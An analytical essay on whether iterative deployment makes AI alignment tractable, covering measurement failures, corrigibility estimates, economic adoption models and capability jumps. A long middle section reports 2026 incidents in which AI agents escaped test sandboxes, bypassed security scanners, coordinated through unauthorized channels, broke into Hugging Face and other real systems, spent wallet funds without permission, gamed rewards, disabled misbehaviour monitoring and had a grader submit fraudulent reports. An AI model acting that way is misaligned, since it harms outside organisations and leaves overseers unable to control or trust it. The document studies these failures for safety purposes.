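Wentworth concluded that his measure was poor, because the room stayed well below the outdoor temperature even with the machine off. One hose cooled the room 2.6°F below its temperature with the machine off, and two hoses cooled it 5.1°F below, about the factor of two he had originally expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance. His main lesson was that a measure chosen in advance often fails to capture what its author intended. Developers face the same difficulty when they decide before a release which measurements they will use to judge whether a model is safe.

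The air conditioner supports Wentworth's thesis less than it first appears to, because experts had noticed the fault. Wentworth reported during the discussion that the US Department of Energy had written an efficiency rating that counted the incoming outdoor air. The department put 80% of the weight on a test in which it was only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors, so the rating barely reflected the problem. AI developers are more like those experts than like Amazon's customers, since finding faults is part of their job. The example still shows how a fault that specialists know about can survive because the official measure is lenient.

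### How much is extra time worth?

Several readers of the air-conditioner essay thought Wentworth had drawn too sharp a line between problems people notice and problems they don't. One pointed out that a problem might escape weeks of searching but not months or years. Wentworth replied with a toy model in which a group can eventually find 80% of a system's problems but will never find the remaining 20%, because the right questions will not occur to them. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on.

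After seven weeks this group has found 70% of all the problems, and after a little over two years about 79.5%. Almost all the problems it has missed by then are ones it will never find. If any of those is fatal, more time cannot save the group. Wentworth concluded that anyone who thinks a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier has to argue that every fatal problem can be found.

The reader answered that the case for extra time needs only *some* chance that every fatal problem can be found. A little arithmetic supports this. Let q be the chance that every fatal problem can be found, and f the chance that, if so, people find them all in the time they have. The chance of survival is then q × f. If q is 0.5 and extra time raises f from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of survival rises from 25% to 45%. If q is only 0.02, it rises from 1% to 1.8%. Extra time improves the odds in both cases, but in the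 second it leaves people almost as badly off as before.

The reader was right about the logic, and the remaining dispute is about the size of q. Wentworth conceded that q is not literally zero, but he thought it would be "one hell of a miracle" if there were no such problems, and he considered the chance too small to plan around. His evidence included charities that have little effect and medical studies that other researchers cannot replicate, but nothing specific to AI.

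Another reader asked whether fifty years of iteration would find few more problems than six months. Wentworth said yes, because he thought people tend to notice a fault within minutes or not at all, depending on whether they have the mental tools to ask the relevant question. The reader objected that a fault nobody has found in six months may typically take a year or more to find, and that Wentworth was assuming almost all problems are either very easy or very hard.

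Wentworth's own examples suggest that calendar time is valuable for finding the slow, hidden harms he worries about. People did eventually discover what leaded petrol was doing, but it took decades of use. Medical researchers have measured how often their findings fail to replicate, which is how Wentworth could cite the figure. In both cases, long experience revealed a problem that a short trial would have missed. However, small steps in quick succession would not provide the time needed for this.

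Wentworth hopes that researchers will develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems, and he grants that more time would help them do it, but he doubts the value of spending that time with deployed systems. His critic suggested that developers could use strong but still manageable AI to demonstrate alignment problems to sceptical researchers, try out solutions and help with alignment research. Wentworth replied that demonstrations and trials work only for problems people can see, and that AI will not be much help with the hard parts of alignment until it is also good enough to drive its own rapid improvement.

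One commenter raised the opposite objection to the essay, that obvious problems are dangerous too. The commenter argued that humanity has suffered from epidemics for thousands of years and still hasn't taken some of the simplest precautions, such as ending research that makes viruses more dangerous. Wentworth accepted the point. The objection concerns the fifth premise, that people act on what they know, which neither slower progress nor smaller steps would guarantee.

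### Harms's estimate

Max Harms has proposed a way to build corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it and shut it down. In a longer reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he asks whether developers who already had a roughly corrigible system could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible. Harms thinks this would probably fail. Wentworth is sure it would, but Harms sees no proof.

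Harms imagines a system as capable as a thousand very fast people with an IQ of 150. Its developers can read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps for it, and they are extremely cautious. He sorts Wentworth's objections into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for a sudden jump in capability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what the developers really want. If these are independent, the chance of success is:

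0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

On these figures, ruling out sudden jumps entirely would raise the chance of success only from 11% to 15%, because deception and confusion would still defeat most attempts. Harms presents the numbers as thinking out loud, and they may understate the benefit of small steps. Developers might find it easier to catch deception in a system only slightly more capable than one they already understand, so the three dangers may not be independent.

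Harms expects a roughly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them. In a response published with the essay, Wentworth objected that training acts only on a system's outputs, so it can reward a convincing report of such a search just as much as a real search. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who passes a test might have cheated or memorised a few tricks, but the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation of the principles, and each success is further evidence that the student understands. Wentworth replied that people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and may even draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

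Small steps are relevant to only part of this disagreement. If developers had established that passing a certain test goes with honest reasoning in one generation of systems, a small step would make this more likely to hold in the next. It would not help them establish the connection in the first place.

### Two economic models

Economists have studied the related problem of how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning whether it is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends slow adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that the need to learn often favours fast adoption. The papers reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about where the learning comes from.

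Acemoglu and Lensman consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can no longer switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as a possible example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

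Society learns simply by waiting. Let μ be the believed chance that a disaster lies ahead, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, the belief falls according to:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the numerical example, the belief that there will be a disaster starts at 20%, and the disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. By the formula, twenty years without a disaster lower the belief to about 8%, and forty lower it to about 3%. The rate of learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so early adoption exposes society to damage without speeding up learning. The best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and extend use as confidence grows.

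Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because it increases the damage a disaster would do and makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the large benefits still to come. This holds when the potential damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

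Gans assumes instead that society discovers harm by using the technology. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x, the share of possible adoption that takes place. When no harm appears, the believed chance of harm falls from μ to:

μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

Without adoption, x is zero and the planner's belief does not change, while full adoption makes x one and reveals the truth. If adoption is reversible, a planner may adopt a technology that looks like a bad bet, because learning from the experience is valuable in itself.

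Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that the damage would be 4 if it is. The expected result of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, a loss. Society stops if harm appears, but there is a 70% chance that it doesn't, and society can then use the technology safely in the second period. If society values a second-period benefit at 0.9 of one today, this adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, and the total becomes +0.43.

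Gans then compares learning through use with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives without adoption. The table shows how each affects adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody can learn. An optimistic planner is one who expects the technology to do more good than harm even before learning more.

| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
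|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The economic case for deploying early is thus strongest when society can learn only through use and can go back if things turn out badly. OpenAI comes close to the first condition because it doubts that safety can be proved in advance, and its ability to withdraw GPT-4o within days met the second. The second condition is not met when a developer publishes a model's weights, or when a society has reorganised its schools or workplaces around AI. Gans also notes that if his model had more than two periods, even a pessimist facing irreversible adoption might begin with a little use and increase it after several rounds of observation. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 followed a similar pattern.

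The better assumption about learning depends on the harm. Gans thinks that lab learning works well when lab conditions resemble those in the world, as in tests of drugs and buildings, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Tests of a chatbot can't easily show how students will study once they all have one. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption, but they leave learning from early use to future work. The two positions are compatible if a small deployment teaches people most of what a large one would.

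Neither model has generations or steps between them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, capability rises smoothly, and they still recommend decades of caution, so smooth progress alone does not make rapid deployment wise. They also find that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, because they weigh only their own losses. Their remedies include taxing use and banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

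Both models assume that society survives a disaster and knows it has happened. In Gans's model, harm can go unnoticed when few people use the technology, but the planner always detects it under full adoption. For the kind of problem Wentworth describes, a decade without apparent harm would be equally likely whether the technology was harmful or safe. A planner following either model would still treat that decade as evidence of safety and adopt more of the technology each year.

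## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts of AI systems that left their test environments, entered other organisations' computers or worked around limits that staff had set. Readers can use the dates to work out how long it takes to correct such failures in practice and, in a few cases, whether a fix held. Most of these failures happened in training or testing, so they are better evidence about learning from internal use than about learning from public release.

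### Staged access inside OpenAI

The case that best fits the theory is a general-purpose OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave limited access, only to its staff, and monitored what the model did.

Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission, and spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and carried on after a security scanner had blocked it. A series of actions could each look acceptable and still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing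 evaluations had missed this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which it had been doing poorly. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and gave users better ways to inspect the work. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

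All five stages of the loop are present, but this was a case of gradual exposure, as with GPT-2, rather than a gradual gain in capability. The model differed markedly from its predecessors, at least in persistence, and OpenAI limited how many people could use it. Staged access can therefore partly replace the small steps that the argument relies on, because a developer can learn from a large step if only a few people are exposed to it.

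This protection fails if the system can reach people beyond its intended users. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### The run-up to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July. The same day, its investigators found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took some private data and code.

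In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents using an unauthorized communication channel. The agents were looking for ways to make the test's scorer accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the events that led up to the attack:

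- On 12 May an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents.
- On 26 May agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Over the next two days OpenAI removed their access and blocked the weaknesses it had found.
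- On 7 July the tests resumed, and on 8 July agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

People at OpenAI noticed the problem in May, more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important the communication between agents was. They repaired a security weakness, but the agents were still willing to cheat and cooperate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company later concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

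OpenAI also had safeguards that it had not applied to these tests. It was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had failed to apply lessons from one setting to another, and that failure had nothing to do with the size of the capability gain between generations.

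The attack was possible because OpenAI had trained the research model that drove most of it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The model's size was not the main problem, since it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released commercially.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had stopped the tests the day before and shut down the whole family of research models between 23 and 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. In June, the staff who received the alert had let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

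### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

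In the exercises, the models were asked to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe everything they attacked was part of the exercise.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers re-ran the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

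The first account described it as somewhat reassuring that Anthropic's newest model, an internal one, ended its attack after realising that the target was real. When researchers re-ran the episode, the model usually carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck. A developer that learns from a handful of incidents can easily end up too reassured or too alarmed.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

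Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the corrections. The company paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, with new monitors that alert a person and block attempts to leave the test environment. Some training tasks remained paused.

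Anthropic was already correcting earlier faults when the incidents occurred. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. By spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. Smaller steps in capability would not have solved this problem, which came from the volume of new training material.

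### The delays

The dates below are for these incidents and three others involving OpenAI's systems. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the government on 10 September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet, without permission, to complete a task. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training session.

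| Failure | Happened | Developer noticed | Disclosed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first known breach | January | August | September | New monitors by 31 August |
| Anthropic, earliest of the next three | April | 24 July | 30 July | New monitors by 31 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | — |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | — |
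| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Models shut down by 29 July; some work still awaiting upgrades on 26 August |
| OpenAI, training escape | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | Training pause of disputed length |

A dash marks a correction without a clear date of its own. If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, the formula for step size also gives the growth that would take place before a developer even notices a failure:

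| Failure | Days before the developer noticed | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | 182–242 | 2.8–4.0x |
| Anthropic, April | 85–114 | 1.6–1.9x |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 | 1.3–1.5x |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 67–96 | 1.5–1.7x |
| Hugging Face, from the attack | 9 | 1.1x |
| Hugging Face, from the internet access of 26 May | 55 | 1.4x |
| Training escape | 5 at most | 1.0x |

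Some figures are ranges because the developer gave only a month. The last figure for Hugging Face runs to 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack, although one of its teams had seen part of the problem in May.

Noticing a problem is only the first part of a correction cycle. Anthropic made its corrections on 31 August, four to five months after its April breach, and at the assumed rate capability would have more than doubled in that time. Its January breach, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was worse by the argument's standard. Before anyone noticed it, three newer models had also broken into real systems, so the lesson came too late to prevent those breaches.

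Other faults lasted even longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were missing from contractors' conversations until April 2026. This was the company's lapse rather than a model's misbehaviour, but a developer that relies on its safeguards needs to notice such lapses too.

However, most of this delay was not due to the technology. Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents in a day. The office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. If the new monitors work, Anthropic could notice a similar breach in minutes rather than months, without any change in the pace of AI progress. Diagnosis may be harder to speed up. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its first explanation, and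 it still has no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### Whether the failures recurred

A failure that returns after a correction is evidence against carry-over only if it returns in a later generation of models. OpenAI's fix of early July failed within days, but the same research model was active before and after it, so a gain in capability does not explain the failure. More likely, OpenAI had corrected the wrong thing.

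The events of 19 July come closer to a real test. In another evaluation, a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. It used material that earlier agents had left behind, so one model's failure made the same failure easier for the next. But OpenAI had not yet diagnosed the first failure, so it had no finished correction to apply to the second model.

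The escape of 20 September came after the August reforms and was again a failure to contain an agent in training. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed internal model. A new generation of model may have defeated an old fix, or an existing model may have found a gap the reforms had not covered. These explanations have different implications for step size, and the public evidence does not settle which is correct.

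After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to elicit similar misbehavior from its models, and the results offer a better comparison across models. The first figure below is the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action during a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. The second is the share in which it tried to leave a restricted environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave |
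|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave became much rarer in the newest models, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and that models may act differently when they recognise that they are in a simulation.

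Mythos 5 is the outlier, and a difference in capability does not explain it well. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because staff found it more pleasant to use and the alignment evaluations of the time showed only a small regression. It now considers this a mistake. Both versions belonged to the same generation, so the choice made the model less safe without any gain in capability, much as the GPT-4o update had.

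The newer models' lower rates are also weak evidence that Anthropic learned from its breaches. The company was not closely tracking biased reasoning until it investigated the breaches, and it credits the decline in biased reasoning to training changes made for other reasons. It has since shown that more alignment training reduces the problem. When researchers gave more of this training to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale where 10 is worst. The released model scored 4.1. If future models keep this improvement, it will be a better example of lessons carrying over to later models than anything in the record of the incidents.

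### Disclosures in October and November

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini noted that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site refused it access, while repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. Another AI system, assigned to grade the work, did not consistently mark it down. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, one of these grading systems tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

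Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled parts of an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026). This matters more to the argument than another break-in would, because a developer cannot assume that monitoring will reveal failures if the monitored systems can impair it.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing and, according to Infobae, had disclosed only 27 of those cases. It also alleges that the training pause announced on 25 September lasted five days. No court has tested these claims. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that the company has investigated, notified those affected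 and strengthened its safeguards.

If the pause was as short as California says, OpenAI could have installed a new control but would hardly have had time to find out whether it worked. The length matters less if OpenAI had most of the fix ready beforehand. Pausing also risks a larger jump in capability later.

Testing can also lead a developer to hold a model back. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This case has no delay to compute because the company withheld the model before its public release. Inc. Russia reported in November that the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

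### Two readings of the record

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that it worked. People survived every failure and regained control of the systems involved. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped tests, shut down or retrained models, and paused valuable research. One company's disclosure led the other to find breaches that it would otherwise have missed for longer. Anthropic also has a plausible account of one cause, which is training on flawed tasks that reward cheating. A version of Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained on such tasks attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did.

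Critics can point out that people outside the companies bore much of the burden. According to California's complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. Earlier in the year, a separate group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI said nothing about it for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The people affected had not chosen to take part in a trial. Staged access is supposed to let the developer decide who is exposed, but in these cases that depended on what the agents did.

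The critics also claim that stronger models brought new kinds of failure. This is true of OpenAI's incidents but less clearly of Anthropic's. At OpenAI, agents on unrelated tasks organised an attack together, which the company called the first known case of its kind. Anthropic considers its incidents more severe examples of faults it had already seen. In February it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, and in August it raised the rating to low.

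On balance, the incidents support a modest version of the case for learning by deploying. Developers could usually fix the problems they understood, and they learned things that no existing test would have revealed. They were much worse at noticing failures and acting on early signs. Smaller capability gains would have done little about either weakness. Monitoring every internal test and giving someone clear authority to stop one might have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

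### What the survivors leave out

The incidents provide the least evidence about survival, on which the whole argument rests. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarizes a METR assessment, the agents inside four leading developers could plausibly have started small operations outside human control but could not have made them highly robust against an active effort to shut them down. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack came later and was probably more capable, but OpenAI still shut it down within days of identifying it.

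In the toy model of step size, the risk p is zero for any system too weak to cause an unrecoverable failure, however badly it behaves. Eighty survivable incidents are therefore no evidence that p will stay low once systems are strong enough to cause such a failure. The incidents do show how people respond to a failure when they still have time to respond.

Even that evidence is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June, when the company might have prevented the attack. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other organisations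 access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of the four organisations, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

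## Sudden jumps in capability

Developers who use one system's failures to make the next one safe are relying on the next one not to be far stronger than they expect. Google DeepMind thinks that large jumps in general ability, relative to the growth in computing power, data and research effort, are unlikely, for four reasons:

- Such jumps have been rare in other technologies.
- Broad measures of AI ability have risen smoothly.
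- Dramatic gains on single tasks have been rare, and some were artefacts of measurement.
- The mechanisms people have proposed for a future jump look weak.

DeepMind made this argument in 2025, mostly from studies from 2024 or earlier, so it can now be tested against the models released since then.

### Jumps in other technologies

DeepMind argues that when companies spend billions on improving something, the research divides into many streams, each on its own subproblem. If progress requires all of them, a breakthrough in one has little effect until the others catch up. If the streams can substitute for each other, progress is the sum of many contributions, and good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. Researchers also take the easiest gains first, which makes it harder to find a single insight that improves everything at once.

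A little statistics shows how far this argument goes. Suppose progress is the sum of n equal streams, s is how much one stream varies relative to its average, and r is the correlation between any two streams. Total progress then varies, relative to its own average, by:

s × √((1 − r)/n + r)

With 100 unrelated streams, the total varies a tenth as much as a single stream, relative to its size. If the correlation between streams is 0.1, it varies a third as much, and adding more streams makes almost no difference. DeepMind's argument therefore depends on its expectation that the streams will be "at least partially decorrelated". The argument would not cover a new training method that speeds up every stream.

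The historical evidence comes mainly from AI Impacts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that had clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts another 53 events that were smaller or less certain. One of the first large examples was the nuclear weapon, which Discover described as a jump of about 6,000 years. But a famous breakthrough may not cause a jump in the measure people care about. AI Impacts found that penicillin, for example, did not put US deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of their earlier trend.

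These counts exaggerate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and offered payments for strong examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that 4 in 50 technologies, or 8%, show a "big" discontinuity, though this might still be too high. The estimate starts with the 12 of 50 technologies that appeared to show one and relies on a guess that a third of those would survive closer investigation.

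AI Impacts measures jumps against a trend over time, while DeepMind's claim is about jumps relative to inputs. Nuclear weapons were probably jumps by both standards, since no amount of spending on chemical explosives could have matched them. They came from a new physical process, and DeepMind makes an exception for changes like that, saying that a large enough shift in how people build AI would force it to reconsider its whole approach. The history therefore supports DeepMind's view that jumps are uncommon, but a risk of several percent is high if a single jump could be fatal.

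### Broad measures of ability

DeepMind's second reason is that scores combining many tasks have been fairly easy to predict. Owen (2024) extrapolated results on two broad benchmarks to models trained with ten times as much computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks. The most important factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

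An error of 20 percentage points is large for safety planning. A developer that expected a model to succeed 50% of the time might find that it succeeded 70% of the time. The models in these studies also learned mainly by predicting text, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

DeepMind's expectation has held up well on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the newer models. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was about 16 points a year.

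The arrival of reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Capability did not jump suddenly, and developers had time to respond to the faster pace. But a forecast based on the old rate would have been about 7 points too low after a year, or about half a year of progress at the new rate.

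Scores also rise less evenly from one model to the next than the trend line suggests. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points higher than its o1-mini had three months earlier, while the average rate of improvement would have produced a gain of less than 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record more than three months later, by only 2 points. The trend is smooth partly because several companies take turns setting records, but each company has to learn from its own sequence of models.

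### Leaps on single tasks

AI researchers use "emergence" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They and others found many tasks on which models did no better than chance until they passed a certain size, when their scores rose abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens, which are short pieces of text, and that a model gets a point only if all ten are right. If each token is independent, the score rises late and steeply, like success at the 32-step network attack:

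| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models partial credit for answers instead of marking them simply right or wrong, many of the apparent jumps in capability became smooth curves. Having data from too few models can also make smooth progress look sudden. Ruan and colleagues pointed out that this can happen when only five models cover a huge range of computing power, and they accurately predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

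DeepMind adds that most reported leaps were smaller than 50 percentage points. It found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%. A gain that large would be needed for the worst risks to surprise a developer. The few cases included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because larger language models tended to do worse on it. Each had used at least about ten times as much computing power as the model before it, so a developer that trained an intermediate model might have anticipated the gain.

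However, DeepMind doubts that this settles the matter, because people usually care whether the whole answer is right. A program that is 90% correct may not run. DeepMind also suspects that the smooth measures were chosen in hindsight, since researchers found them only after they had seen the leap. A developer that does not know which ability is about to emerge will not know which smooth measure to watch. The emergence debate therefore shows that many leaps had a gradual cause, but not that anyone could have used it to predict them.

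A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, in which a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra and called the model "a noticeable step-function change".

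The field as a whole passed through intermediate steps, though quickly, while OpenAI had fewer because its released models went from 7.8% to 62.7% in one generation. On a broader measure, however, Astra was an ordinary improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index and level with Claude Fable 5.1. The difference had looked smaller at launch, when OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed a finding of "similar performance" to Sol on the index. DeepMind predicts roughly this pattern, with a large gain on a narrow skill while general ability rises smoothly. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world.

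### Thresholds

DeepMind takes thresholds most seriously among the proposed mechanisms for future jumps. For example, a model might gain many new abilities at once when its reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. DeepMind's own, more modest example is that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers only above a certain model size. Below that size, answering directly works better. But performance with step-by-step reasoning rises smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the point where it overtakes direct answering. DeepMind expects thresholds to matter little because they also exist in other technologies, where jumps are rare.

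ARC Prize found something closer to a real threshold, which it called a "binary-like pattern". Once a strong model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra, with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. If dangerous tasks follow the same pattern, a developer may see little intermediate performance between a model that fumbles and one that is competent.

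### More from the same model

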